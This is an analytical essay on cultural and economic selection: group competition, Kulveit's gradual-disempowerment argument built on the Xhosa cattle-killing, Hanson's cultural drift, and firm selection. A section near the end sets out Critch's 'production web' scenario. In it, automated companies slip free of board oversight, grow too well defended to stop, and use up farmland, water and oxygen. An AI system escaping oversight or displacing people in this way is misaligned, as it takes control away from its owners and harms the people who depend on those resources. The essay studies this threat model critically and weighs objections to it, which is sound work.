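Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995) used ethnographic records from New Guinea, where groups often fought and the losers sometimes ceased to exist as groups, to estimate how often such extinctions happened. From those rates they calculated that a beneficial norm could spread to most groups in 500 to 1,000 years, or 20 to 40 generations of 25 years. For the norm to spread from a tenth of all groups to nine tenths in that time, groups with it would have to multiply roughly 12 to 25 per cent faster per generation than the rest. The extinction rates would allow this speed if norms decided which groups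 survived, but some groups presumably lost because they were small or unlucky.

Conquest at this pace could help explain the growth of states over several thousand years, but it is much too slow to explain a change like the fall in Italian family size. Differences in birth rates can work faster. Hout, Greeley and Wilde (2001) found that these differences, more than conversions, drove the growth and decline of Protestant churches in the United States during the twentieth century. But this could have happened without any competition between churches as groups, because parents in some churches had more children and taught them their religion.

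### A field test in Kenya

If competition between cultural groups has shaped norms of cooperation, people should feel more obliged to help strangers who share their culture than strangers who don't. Handley and Mathew tested this among the Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana, four herding peoples of northern Kenya who compete for water and pasture. They asked 759 people from nine clans whether they agreed with each of 49 norms. Nearly all of them also judged 16 short stories in which someone could, for example, share a well with a stranger or steal his animals.

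F_ST, the share of cultural variation that lies between groups, was at most 0.058 between clans and ranged from 0.087 to 0.215 between the four peoples. In Handley and Mathew's statistical model, an increase in F_ST from 0.05 to 0.15 nearly halved the probability that a person would approve of cooperating with members of the other group. Geographic distance had no significant effect.

This evidence is weaker than it seems. Handley and Mathew assigned the same F_ST, the average over all six pairs of peoples, to nearly all the stories about a stranger from another people. The study therefore mostly compares attitudes to insiders with attitudes to outsiders, and many theories predict that people favour insiders. Only the Rendille judged stories about one particular other people, the Samburu. They approved of helping Samburu more often than helping Rendille of another clan, although the other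 Rendille were culturally closer to them. Handley and Mathew attribute this to the Rendille's military weakness and need for the Samburu's friendship, and suggest that Rendille elders may have worked out the norm by deliberation. Cultural difference was also strongly correlated with distance (0.93), which makes their effects hard to separate.

Cattle raids provide a better argument for their view. In one Turkana area, raiding causes half of all deaths among adult men. Herders know this, and elders periodically try to negotiate peace. Yet the ban on raiding protects only other Turkana, nearly a million people who are mostly strangers to one another. If people simply adopted whatever norms served them, one would expect the ban to extend to neighbouring peoples too. Competition between peoples would produce this pattern, but so might the difficulty of enforcing a treaty on people who don't share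 the same courts and elders. The second explanation is simpler, and the survey can't rule it out.

Handley and Mathew consider a study of companies the most direct evidence so far. It found that more competition between firms increased cooperation within them.

### The dispute over cultural group selection

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in a 2012 essay, *The False Allure of Group Selection*, that accounts of cultural selection between groups are natural selection in name only. Genes mutate at random and succeed by leaving more copies of themselves. People often design institutions, however, and a successful empire usually grows larger or richer instead of producing many small empires like itself. In Pinker's view, calling this process selection adds nothing to an ordinary history of conquest.

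The evolutionary biologist David Queller, quoted in the blog post *The debate about cultural selection* (2018), replied that group selection theory is as rigorous as the alternative he prefers, and that the two describe the same facts in different terms. His preferred approach separates an act's effects on the actor from its effects on others, while group selection theory separates selection within groups from selection between them. His reply defends the mathematics but does not address Pinker's point about deliberate design.

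*Cultural group selection follows Darwin's classic syllogism for the operation of selection*, by Richerson and co-authors, answers Pinker's objection by arguing that selection works on groups, as on anything else, when there is variation, inheritance and differential success. None of these conditions requires the variation to be random. A law that was carefully designed may still have spread only because its rivals died out, as may the Polynesian boatbuilder's hull. Pinker's objection is stronger where people foresee a norm's effects and adopt it everywhere for that reason, since the design then explains most of the norm's spread.

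That reply answered the critics of a 2016 article in which Richerson and many colleagues claimed that cultural group selection plays "an essential role" in explaining human cooperation. Tooby and Cosmides (2016) noted that by the end, the article argued instead for taking it seriously as a basic explanation of large cooperative societies. Such societies are recent in evolutionary terms, so competition between them can hardly have shaped people's cooperative instincts. Krasnow and Delton (2016), in *The sketch is blank*, objected that the evidence consisted of well-known facts, such as that humans have language and religion and punish one another. A theory gets little credit for "predicting" facts that its proponents knew when they devised it.

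Both criticisms seem fair. Richerson and his co-authors replied that they had set out to sketch an empirical case, and they conceded in the 2016 article that no large body of studies had accurately measured the strength of any of the three routes. The Kenyan study partly answers Krasnow and Delton because it tested a prediction with new data.

Competition between groups may not be needed to explain why people cooperate or punish. In *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015) simulated people who punish only some of the time and whose targets can respond by cooperating in future. Under these assumptions, punishment and cooperation evolve because they benefit individuals. This doesn't explain which norms people will enforce, and a disposition to punish can sustain a harmful norm as easily as a useful one.

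*The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* describes a problem called the "cancellation effect" between groups. Groups mostly compete with their neighbours, so if a good norm spreads locally, a group that holds it will soon have little advantage because its neighbours hold it too. Estimates that treat every group as competing equally with every other therefore overstate how easily costly cooperation evolves.

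### The conditions that sorting needs

Competition can favour a good norm only if some group already has it, which is more likely when there are many groups. Suppose each group has a 5 per cent chance of arriving at the norm independently. With 100 groups, at least one will almost certainly do so. With 20 groups the chance is 64 per cent, and with five it is 23 per cent. A single worldwide group would have no other group to compete with or learn from.

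Competition can sort practices only if the differences between groups last longer than the sorting takes, which is a calculated 20 to 40 generations for New Guinea. If contact between groups removed 5 per cent of the difference in each generation, 36 per cent would remain after 20 generations and 13 per cent after 40. Conformist bias and punishment can keep groups different despite such contact, though some writers fear that modern communications and AI will overwhelm them. Sorting by imitation and migration takes less time, but it too reduces the variety on which further sorting depends.

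Finally, the norm has to cause the group's failure, and the failure has to have consequences. A bad norm may do a group great harm without becoming rarer if outsiders cover its losses, its members can't leave, and no neighbour can displace it. The group must also be worse off than its rivals, not just worse off than it could be. Cattle raiding kills men on every side, but a people that gave it up alone might well lose its herds and pasture to those that did not, so in this case competition between groups helps to preserve the harmful practice.

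## Kulveit's and Hanson's cultural accounts of value drift

Competition between groups should at least eliminate a practice that kills everyone who follows it. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit thinks AI will weaken this limit on how harmful a culture can become. The economist Robin Hanson thinks selection stopped keeping shared values functional long before AI. Both treat value drift as a cultural process, but they disagree about what would count as a recovery.

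### Why harmful culture needed living people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, the state and culture without any AI system seizing power. In their view, all three have served people fairly well because they could not run without human participation. In culture, an idea lasted only if people remembered it, thought it worth repeating and lived long enough to pass it on. AI systems can now produce ideas, pass them to one another and influence which ones people see, so an idea may need people less at every step.

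Kulveit (2026), in *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, illustrates the old limit with cake recipes. Some recipes spread because the cake tastes good, and others perhaps because it photographs well, but no recipe is millions of words long or kills the person who bakes it. People rarely notice such limits because they have never seen a culture without them. The limits still allow a great deal of harm. Kulveit observes that the worst lasting ideologies mostly harmed outsiders, so the communities that held them survived.

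He compares this with infectious disease. A pathogen that kills quickly has less time to spread. For example, if a mild strain infects two people a week for three weeks, while a severe one infects three people in a week and then kills its host, the mild strain causes six new cases per host and the severe one only three. But this applies only to hosts that the pathogen depends on to spread. If it circulates in one species and occasionally infects another, it can be very deadly to the second species without spreading any less. Kulveit fears that people will be in the position of the second species when ideas spread mainly among AI systems.

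### What happened to the Xhosa

Kulveit's historical example is the Xhosa cattle-killing of 1856–57, in what is now the Eastern Cape of South Africa. A teenage girl named Nongqawuse said the spirits had told her that if the Xhosa killed their cattle and destroyed their corn, the dead would rise and bring better cattle. According to Kulveit, the Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle, about 40,000 people starved, and the belief died out along with the community it had destroyed.

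Peires's *The Central Beliefs of the Xhosa Cattle-Killing* (1987) gives the same two figures and adds that at least another 40,000 people left home to look for food. Peires takes the number of cattle from a letter of January 1857, four months before the killing ended, but says it agrees with his own estimate. Daily Dispatch's *Disease and dispossession the catalyst behind great cattle killing* (2026) puts the number at 300,000 to 400,000.

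Kulveit's explanation of why the belief ended is weaker. According to *‘Soft’ Believers and ‘Hard’ Unbelievers in the Xhosa Cattle-Killing* (Peires 1986), Nongqawuse first set a date in August 1856 for the dead to rise. They did not rise then, or in November, January or February, and the movement ended after a final disappointment in May 1857. By then, some 80 per cent of the Xhosa were dead or wandering in search of food. That share and the numbers of dead and displaced imply a population of about 100,000. About 85 per cent of adult men had killed their cattle. So even if all the dead came from believing households, about half of the believers were still alive when the belief ended. They presumably gave it up because the prophecy had failed, and AI systems might also drop a prediction that failed so publicly.

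The prophecy lasted as long as it did partly because not everyone believed it. Nongqawuse and her uncle blamed each failure on the minority who had kept their cattle, saying the new herds would not rise until the old ones were gone. Believers put so much pressure on this minority that the country came close to civil war.

The Xhosa also had practical reasons to kill their cattle. Lungsickness, an incurable cattle disease, had arrived on a ship in 1853, and one chief lost 2,400 of his 2,500 animals. People could not eat the meat of infected cattle or legally sell the hides of those that died of the disease, so many were already slaughtering their herds before Nongqawuse's prophecy. Peires considers the disease a necessary but not sufficient cause of the movement. Chief Anta, whose herds escaped the disease, ruled the only Xhosa chiefdom that refused entirely to kill its cattle. Chief Feni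 held out for nearly a year and began killing when the disease reached his own cattle, although the prophecy had by then failed four times. But the neighbouring Mfengu lost 90 per cent or more of their cattle, and almost all of them refused to kill the rest. The historian J. J. Klaas, interviewed in eNCA's *Colonial narratives*, puts more weight on the disease and argues that people killed their cattle to stop it from spreading.

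A reader of Kulveit's essay pointed out that there are now more than nine million Xhosa. The cattle-killing therefore shows how much a belief can harm the people who hold it before they abandon it, rather than a belief dying out because the people who held it died.

### How much a variant depends on people

The general argument can survive without the Xhosa, and a simple model makes it more precise. The model and its numbers are only an illustration and do not come from Kulveit. Suppose that a harmful variant reduces copying by people by a fraction c, because it kills them or because they see the damage and keep away. It increases copying by AI systems by a fraction g, and people account for a share h of its spread. If an ordinary variant exactly replaces itself in each round, the harmful one multiplies by

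h(1 − c) + (1 − h)(1 + g).

This is greater than 1, so that the variant grows, if

(1 − h)g > h c.

With c = 0.3 and g = 0.5, the variant starts to grow once h falls below 0.625. It shrinks by 22 per cent per round if people do 90 per cent of the copying, but grows by 10 per cent if they do half. A harmful variant can therefore start to spread while people still do most of the copying.

One commenter objected that Kulveit's argument also implies that world culture should have become as hostile as possible to the Xhosa, since most of the world's ideas don't need Xhosa minds either. Another asked why one should expect hostility rather than indifference.

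The model supports the second commenter. If the variant gains nothing from AI copying, g is zero and its growth is −hc, which is never positive. As people's share of the copying falls, the variant is penalized less for harming them, but it still gains nothing by doing so. Diseases that people hardly ever pass on also vary in how much they harm people. Rabies and West Nile virus both circulate in other animals, but rabies kills almost everyone who develops symptoms, while most people who catch West Nile virus never notice.

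Selection favours active harm only if the harm itself helps the variant spread. If a harmful variant has some other feature that appeals to AI systems, a harmless variant with the same feature would do better. The harmless version gains about 35 per cent on the harmful one in each round if people do 90 per cent of the copying, but only about 2 per cent if they do 10 per cent. Luck or a head start could easily outweigh that smaller advantage.

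The danger that Kulveit considers most plausible does meet this condition. He expects successful variants to persuade people to spend their resources spreading the variant through AI. The variant spreads by using the resources people give up, so a version that took nothing from them would not spread as well.

Settler farming, another example from Xhosa history, could spread without any Xhosa adopting it. It gained from their losses, because the colonial government gave away almost all their remaining land after the famine. But the colony still wanted workers, and according to Peires, more than 29,000 Xhosa had registered for labour there by the end of 1857. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI will remove this kind of need for people.

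The model also assumes that people and AI systems learn from a common pool, which keeps h fixed. Suppose instead that each kind of host copies only its own kind, and that people start with 70 per cent of the variant's copies. The total falls by 6 per cent in the first round but is 2 per cent above its starting level after the second, although the formula predicts a decline. The total recovers because the AI copies have more than doubled, while people's use of the variant has halved. Since people are giving the variant up, it could then harm them only through what AI systems do.

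Kulveit's own example of an idea spreading through AI looks rather like this. In May 2024, Google's AI suggested adding glue to pizza sauce, which came from an old Reddit joke. A journalist tried it and wrote about it, and AI systems then cited the article when they recommended an eighth of a cup of glue. The recipe spread in AI output, but there is no sign that it caught on among cooks.

### Whether people would still choose their culture

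Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that the need for productive, living people used to limit culture, and that AI could remove this limit on what gets produced. But Davidson expects people to keep most of the wealth and therefore to decide which culture sells. He also expects that people whom AI exploits will visibly do badly and lose status, and that others will copy those who are flourishing. In the model, people's choices would keep both h and c high. Davidson says this argument isn't conclusive.

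This defence works best against harm that is quick, visible and unevenly spread. A gambler's neighbours can see what gambling has done to him. If the harm takes decades or falls on everyone equally, people have no better-off neighbour to copy. A commenter on Kulveit's essay makes a similar point about beliefs that are held worldwide or do no immediate damage.

Another commenter argues that money doesn't protect people from ideas, because culture helps determine what they want to do with it. The philosopher William MacAskill, for instance, has persuaded many people to redirect their wealth and careers without being superhumanly persuasive. Kulveit remarks that if the Xhosa had voted, they would have voted to kill the cattle. *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* warns against relying on one part of society to protect the others, because a reduced need for people weakens the economy,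 the state and culture at once. Davidson partly agrees. He thinks very anti-human cultures could evolve if people lost their wealth and legal protections.

Social media is a poor test of the model because people wrote, read and shared the posts as it grew, so h was high and the model would not predict a catastrophe. Platforms can spread ideas whether or not the believers are sane or successful, and one of Kulveit's commenters is reassured that their effects have been survivable. The commenter puts the probability of an existentially bad version of the threat at perhaps 10 per cent, provided that people have trustworthy AI advisers.

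### Ideologies that welcome replacement by AI

Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* examines why some people already believe that it would be good, heroic or inevitable for AI to replace humanity. Most people who build advanced AI, he writes, know the basic arguments that it could be disastrous, but they also want to think of themselves as good. Successionism, the belief that AI should or will replace us, relieves the discomfort of this conflict. It can draw on ideas that were already popular, such as disgust at human cruelty, concern for ever more kinds of beings, faith in progress, and Hans Moravec's description of future machines as "mind children". Nobody has to design the combination, because people try out different versions and repeat the ones that make them feel better, which would be a case of content bias. Kulveit thinks AI personas may reinforce the belief, and he expects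 disempowerment to feel fine because people will have a culture that describes it as moral progress.

Successionism can escape the old limit on harmful culture even if all its hosts are human. Believing in it does a person almost no harm today, and if AI did replace humanity, believers and unbelievers would suffer alike, so selection would not favour the unbelievers.

Kulveit says he will set aside whether successionism is true, but he also calls it false and dangerous. The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that one could write much the same essay about the belief that AI is dangerous. Another commenter mentioned the economist Tyler Cowen's suggestion that this belief appeals to people partly because they feel they have a secret, high-stakes insight. The commenter added that if relief from discomfort explained nearly all beliefs, it would discredit nearly all of them.

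Kulveit replied that many ideas spread because they are useful, such as stopping at red lights, but that successionism is not useful in this way. He says that hardly any philosophers endorse it, and that questions about value are so difficult that people can find profound-sounding reasons for almost any position. If he is right, the popularity of successionism is poor evidence for it. But explaining why people believe something does not show that it is false, so his case against successionism has to rest on the separate arguments in his appendix. One of these is that people alive today have no right to make an irreversible decision for everyone who might come later.

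Kulveit's explanation could be tested. He expects the discomfort to be stronger the closer people are to AI development, so successionism should be more common there too. But people who already like the idea may be more likely to take jobs in AI. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to survey the same people before and after they joined an AI company.

### Hanson's case that selection weakened before AI

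Hanson's *Our Big Oops* distinguishes behaviour that individuals can easily vary from norms that others uphold. A shop can try a new payment system by itself, and its competitors can copy it if it works. Hanson thinks this kind of cultural evolution is working very well. But a couple can't decide alone what age is respectable for marriage, or how much education employers should expect. Only a whole community can try out a different norm, so better norms spread mainly when some communities outlast others. Hanson compares such norms to the features that define a biological species, which evolve faster when there are many small species.

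Hanson argues that three hundred years ago there were hundreds of thousands of slow-changing peasant cultures, and that war, famine and disease often destroyed those that went wrong. Since then, nation states have reduced them to a few hundred, and the world's elites now share a single culture. Cultures now rarely die. Norms also go out of date faster, because the world economy doubles in less than 20 years, whereas population once took about a thousand years to double. People also admire activists who change norms for reasons that have little to do with survival. He calls the result cultural drift, which is partly random and partly a predictable return to what people find natural, such as more leisure and less religion.

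A second illustration, which is not Hanson's, shows how these changes compound. Let x be the distance between a culture's norm and the norm that would best help the culture last. Suppose that all kinds of change add d to this distance in each generation. Selection between cultures removes Vkx, where V is the variance among cultures and k is the strength of selection. The distance then settles at

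x = d/(Vk).

If variety and selection both halve while d doubles, the distance slowly grows to eight times its original size. With initial values of d = 1, V = 1 and k = 0.2, it eventually rises from 5 to 40, but after four generations it has reached only about 11. If Hanson is right, most of the damage may not have happened yet.

Hanson's best evidence is low fertility. He expects the world's population to shrink and innovation to stop, after which insular religious groups such as the Amish, who double every 20 years, would take over within a few centuries. At that rate, a group of 300,000 would double 15 times in 300 years and reach nearly 10 billion, if hardly anyone left and nothing else changed. He also lists mental illness, over-regulation and excessive spending on medicine. These are less convincing because he gives no measure of whether they make a culture less likely to last.

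*Considerations on Cultural Drift*, by an interviewer who largely accepts Hanson's diagnosis, finds the claim about innovation the weakest part of his argument. It quotes Boyd, who thinks modern research institutions have made innovation less sensitive to population size and would worry more if only 100,000 people were left. Hanson answers that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics. But the economist Charles Jones, whose model Hanson relies on, says his results are not a forecast. Boyd's objection makes the collapse Hanson predicts less certain, but it doesn't settle whether selection on norms has weakened.

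### Whether more selection would help

Hanson thinks AI could restore selection. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, he expects AI workers to multiply faster than the economy, which would push their wages down to subsistence. Poverty and war could then eliminate AI cultures as they once eliminated peasant ones. He is less sure about variety. Easy communication would push AIs towards a single culture, but different groups might manage the transition differently. He sees no reason AI cultures should naturally drift less than human ones.

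For this to work, AIs must be free to develop cultures independently of humans, so Hanson considers strict human control a neglected downside of AI safety. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he hopes that capitalism will select among AI cultures, as long as people don't shield AIs from it out of love or tie them to human culture out of fear. For human societies, he prefers deliberate steering in *The End of Culture* (2026), which would require better knowledge of how to manage culture, more competent governments and people who value lasting success.

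A commenter on the AI proposal asked why anyone would want more adaptive AI cultures, when the obvious adaptation would be to cut people out. Another complained that "adaptive" could mean that a culture spreads, that its members have more children or that an AI earns more for its owner.

Hanson judges a culture by whether it can persist, because a lineage that dies out can't achieve anything else it values. Kulveit judges it by whether it harms people. The Italian couples who stopped at two children got the families they wanted, so their choice looks like a problem mainly by Hanson's measure. Hanson could count a flourishing AI civilization without humans as a success, but it would be the disaster Kulveit fears.

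In the host-share model, whether stronger selection helps people depends on how much of the copying they do. Doubling both c and g doesn't move the threshold of h = 0.625, below which the harmful variant spreads. But if people do 90 per cent of the copying, the variant shrinks by 44 per cent per round instead of 22, and if they do 30 per cent, it grows by 52 per cent instead of 26. Hanson's remedy could therefore protect people while culture still depends mostly on them, but it would speed up the spread of harmful variants once culture no longer does. Independent AI cultures would bring h close to zero. Tying AI to human culture would keep h high, but if Hanson is right, it would also tie AI to values that selection no longer corrects.

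## The case for economic competition as the main driver

Hanson's hope that capitalism will select among AI cultures relies on an idea that economists worked out before Boyd and Richerson began their work. Firms whose practices make money survive and grow, and those that lose money close. If this process is strong, it could explain much social change without any theory of whom people admire or copy. It would also explain why companies might hand decisions to AI systems even if most of their managers would prefer not to.

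### Profit as the test of survival

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that the usual textbook assumption that firms maximize profit is no guide to action when the future is uncertain. If one investment has a higher average return and another a smaller risk of a large loss, "maximize profit" does not tell a manager which to choose. Alchian suggested that economists look at results instead of motives. Firms that make profits survive and those that make losses disappear, whatever their managers intended.

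In "Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory" (1950), Armen Alchian imagined thousands of drivers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random, when only one road has petrol stations. An observer who knows which road it is can predict where the traffic will be once the tanks run dry, although none of the drivers knew which road had petrol. If the petrol supplies move to another road, some of the drivers stranded there can set off again, and the pattern of traffic changes without anyone changing route.

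The same reasoning applies to wages. Suppose labour-intensive firms spend 60 of every 100 they earn on wages and 30 on machines, while mechanized firms spend 40 and 52. Labour-intensive firms make a profit of 10 and mechanized firms 8. If wages rise by 15 per cent, those profits fall to 1 and 2, so mechanized firms have the better chance of surviving. The industry will come to employ fewer people per machine even if every employer truthfully reports that he has not changed his workforce. Managers' accounts of their own decisions are therefore poor evidence about why an industry changed.

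Firms can survive without being good at what they do, as long as they do better than their actual competitors, and some survivors are just lucky. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses his lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, so a company's long life does not by itself show that its managers are wise.

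Alchian thought that real firms copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, rather than choosing at random. In his view, this explains conventional price mark-ups and accounting ratios. Sometimes a firm copies imperfectly and discovers something better. He compared imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation, and profit to natural selection. So this early statement of the economic account already included payoff-biased copying.

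### Routines and the growth of firms

In 1953, Milton Friedman made the stronger claim that competition would leave only firms that behave as if they maximized profit, so economists could safely assume that they do. Winter (2016), in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, recalls testing this argument with simple models for his doctoral thesis and finding that it depended on several assumptions Friedman had not mentioned. At the very least, profitable firms have to keep doing whatever made them profitable. If every firm chose a new method at random each year, the growth of this year's most profitable firms would not improve next year's methods.

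*An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (Nelson and Winter, 1982) supplied this missing inheritance with the idea of a routine, a way of doing things that a firm repeats without much thought. Routines persist even as a firm's employees change. *Recent Evolutionary Theorizing About Economic Change* (Nelson, 1995) explains that some routines determine how a firm produces, others how much it invests when it makes a profit, and others how it looks for better methods.

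In each round of the model, firms produce according to their routines, the market sets prices, and profitable firms expand while unprofitable ones shrink. Some firms then find a better routine through research or copy one from a competitor. Nelson points out that firms differ from organisms because they can change their routines and have no natural size or lifespan. One therefore has to weight firms by size, instead of counting them, to measure how common a routine is.

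The part of this process that works through growth needs only two kinds of firm. Let s be the share of an industry's capital that belongs to firms with a certain routine. They earn a profit rate of r₁ and all other firms earn r₂, and everyone reinvests the whole profit. If r̄ is the average profit rate, the share changes each year by

Δs = s(1 − s)(r₁ − r₂)/(1 + r̄).

This is another form of the replicator dynamics. If the routine raises profits from 8 to 12 per cent, firms that use it and start with 10 per cent of the capital will have 10.3 per cent after one year and 50 per cent after about 60 years. Fiercer competition speeds this up: if firms with the routine earn 4 per cent and the others lose 8 per cent, those with the routine will have half the capital in 18 years.

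Copying can spread a routine even faster. If profits are 12 and 8 per cent, as before, but firms without the routine also copy it when they meet it, at a rate of 15 per cent a year multiplied by s, the routine reaches half of the industry in about 12 years instead of 60. Most of the change then comes from social learning, even though every firm is competing for profit. Economic competition is clearly a rival to cultural evolution only where practices spread because firms grow, shrink and close.

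### How strongly markets select

Productivity varies widely among firms in the same industry, which suggests that markets do not quickly remove bad practices. In a 2011 review, *What Determines Productivity?*, the economist Chad Syverson reported that in a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity produced almost twice as much from the same measured inputs as a plant at the 10th. In China and India the ratio was more than five to one.

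Wide productivity gaps between firms can persist even when selection is strong, if new inventions open them as fast as competition closes them. Nelson counts lasting differences between firms as a success for his and Winter's models, which produce such differences while better techniques are spreading. How long a particular plant keeps its lead matters more. In the studies Syverson reviewed, plants typically kept 60 to 80 per cent of their advantage from one year to the next. Even at 80 per cent, a plant that starts with almost double another's productivity would be only about 24 per cent ahead after five years. An advantage that fades this quickly gives a plant little time to grow by reinvesting its profits, although some of the apparent fading may be measurement error.

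More recent evidence suggests that selection among firms in the United States has weakened. Ryan Decker, John Haltiwanger and colleagues found in 2020 that firms' hiring had become less responsive to their productivity over recent decades, even though productivity shocks had become more varied. The more productive firms no longer outgrew the others by as much as they once had.

In an experiment published in 2013, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues tested whether profitable practices had already spread by themselves. They gave free management consulting to randomly chosen plants of large Indian textile firms and compared these with other plants. The consultants introduced routines such as recording the causes of defects, maintaining machines on a schedule and tracking stock. Productivity rose by 17 per cent in the first year, and within three years the firms that received the advice had opened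 more plants.

Bloom and colleagues concluded that the firms had not adopted these practices earlier mainly because they lacked information. Some owners had not heard of the practices, and others did not believe they would be profitable. Competition had not forced the badly managed firms to close either. Owners were reluctant to trust anyone outside the family with senior jobs, so even a well-run firm could not easily grow and take its rivals' customers. When the researchers returned nine years after the experiment, the plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted. Many practices had spread to other plants in the same firms, but few had spread to other firms. Firms passed on routines internally, as Nelson and Winter assumed, but selection between firms did very little to spread them.

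Other markets select more effectively. Nearly all growth in output per worker in American retailing in the 1990s came from productive new shops replacing less productive ones that closed, according to a 2006 study by Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan. New branches of national chains played an especially large part. A chain can set up its routines in every new branch, but the Indian owners needed more relatives to do the same. The strength of market selection therefore depends a good deal on how easily a successful firm can reproduce its way of working.

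### The production web and Christiano's objection

AI could make this kind of expansion much easier. Critch tells a story about a "production web" in the essay that introduced robust agent-agnostic processes. Companies adopt software that assists their managers and later replaces them. Mostly automated companies in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing can make deals faster with one another than with companies that wait for people, and eventually they need nothing from companies outside the web. Their boards can no longer tell whether the companies are serving humanity or only appeasing it. By the time people are sure that the companies aren't serving them, the factories are too well defended and too closely tied to people's basic needs to be stopped. Production then gradually uses up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

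In the comments on that essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that competition does not explain why the companies stop serving their owners. A company whose AI was aligned with its shareholders would also automate, join the network of trades and produce as efficiently as possible. Competition might force every company to invest heavily, but it does not determine what the owners do with the proceeds. If food and oxygen were running out, an aligned system would presumably work as hard to secure them as other systems worked to build factories. And if it foresaw a disaster, it could explain the problem to the board.

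Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. At first the automated chief executive meets the board regularly and corrects its course. The board then notices that these meetings slow the company down and tells the system to act without them. The system may warn that its decisions will fit the board's wishes less well, but the board goes ahead because its competitors are doing the same. Every board would like the others to stop, but they fail to agree on it, and antitrust law may make agreement harder. Critch also pointed out that small errors can compound, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. This comparison only works if nobody corrects the errors along the way, and the meetings were meant to correct them.

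Another commenter suggested that aligned AI systems could work out the missing agreement themselves. Critch doubts they will without more research on bargaining and cooperation between them, and he would rather an additional researcher work on that than on alignment.

Christiano and Critch agree that keeping humans around would cost very little in the long run. They disagree about the early stages, when Critch thinks that companies which ignore human values could gain a substantial advantage. In the two-firm model, the speed at which one kind of company displaces the other depends heavily on the size of its advantage. Suppose companies that keep their board meetings start with 90 per cent of all capital. If they grow by 9.9 per cent a year and companies without meetings grow by 10 per cent, it takes about 4,800 years for the share held by companies with meetings to fall to 10 per cent. If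 the rates are 30 and 50 per cent a year instead, it takes about 31 years. Neither Christiano nor Critch estimates the difference in growth rates.

Even in the fast case, the companies with meetings grow by 30 per cent every year, so their owners get richer even as the companies lose market share. The loss of market share therefore doesn't explain how people come to lack food. The larger companies would have to outbid people for something scarce or take it by force. Christiano thinks war and insecure property rights are the most obvious ways such competition could do harm, and that people should consider which treaties could prevent it.

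The slowness of market selection offers only limited reassurance about Critch's scenario, because the boards in it give up control before any of their companies has failed. Believing that careful companies will lose is enough to make them do so. If that belief is mistaken, good evidence about what oversight costs could stop the process, but it could not if careful companies were in fact going bankrupt.

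### Losing influence as workers and consumers

Christiano's objection assumes that people still own the companies. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) starts from the influence people have as workers and consumers. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American GDP, and about 60 per cent of GDP goes to pay for labour. People can buy coffee because others find it worthwhile to grow, ship and brew it, and they have money for it mostly because they can do useful work themselves. They can also deliberately put pressure on companies by striking, boycotting products or refusing to work in certain industries. But an industry that people refuse to work in because they consider it harmful could use AI workers instead.

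Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push firms towards delegating to AI for several reasons. AI systems may eventually make better and faster decisions about investments and supplies, so a firm that insists on strict human oversight would fall behind. A firm can copy a trained system for the price of the computing power, but a human expert takes years to train. Firms that employ people also have to pay social security contributions and comply with minimum wages and safety rules, few of which have an equivalent for AI. And if people expect AI to take over a job, they have less reason to train for it, which makes AI more likely to take it over.

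In Nelson and Winter's models, a firm with a successful innovation usually grows enough to need more workers, even if it needs fewer for each unit of output, and the extra demand raises wages. Workers thus benefit from selection for profit, although nobody selects firms for that purpose. Earlier machines, such as the calculator, took over narrow tasks and left other work for people. If AI can do nearly any task that a growing firm needs done, growth no longer has to raise wages.

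Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich through investments or government payments, but most of the economy no longer depends on what they want. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford basic necessities because AI systems compete with them for land, energy and raw materials. For example, if the economy grew twentyfold while people's share of income fell from 100% to 10%, they would have twice as much money as before. But if land became ten times as expensive, they could afford only a fifth as much of it.

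The argument is strongest for people who live on wages. Owners of capital could keep their influence for longer, as Davidson expects. Governments could also tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues accept that such payments could keep people comfortable, but worry that companies would use their growing wealth to influence the governments that decide on the payments.

### What the economic account takes as given

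Economic competition best explains practices that a single firm can change and whose effects show up in its accounts, such as how it sets prices, which machines it buys and how much it delegates to software. For these practices, it has some advantages over competition between whole cultures, because there are many more firms than nations, a firm can close without anyone dying, and other firms can buy its buildings and hire its staff soon afterwards.

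Economic competition explains less where customers don't decide who survives. Nelson notes that his and Winter's models do not suit medicine or defence, where professional judgement and politics largely determine what succeeds. The law is another doubtful case. Some scholars have argued that common law becomes economically efficient over time, because people keep going to court over inefficient rules until a judge replaces them. Others reply that judges also care about fairness, and that lawyers profit from rules that lead to more lawsuits.

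The most important omission is an explanation of where preferences come from. Nelson and Winter's models take the market environment as given, including what customers are willing to pay for. Preferences are like the petrol stations in Alchian's example. An economist can predict how traffic will change once the stations have moved, but needs another theory to explain why they moved.

What people want can also depend on what the market sold them earlier. Petrol, steam and electric cars competed in the early days of motoring. Nelson describes the view that petrol cars may have won partly through early luck. People who learned to drive in their parents' petrol car then wanted a similar one, and oil companies built filling stations that made petrol cars more convenient. Other historians think that petrol engines were simply better. If luck did matter, the preference for petrol cars was partly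 a result of their success, so using it to explain that success would be circular.

Selection among firms cannot explain the fall in Italian family size, because couples with five children did not go out of business. An economist could still argue that children had become more expensive, because they needed more schooling or because their mothers gave up better wages to look after them. In this explanation, couples respond to prices, and how much they want a third child compared with other things is taken as given. If they wanted a third child less because their neighbours had stopped at two, prices would explain only part of the fall.

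## The case for mental biases and deliberate design over selection

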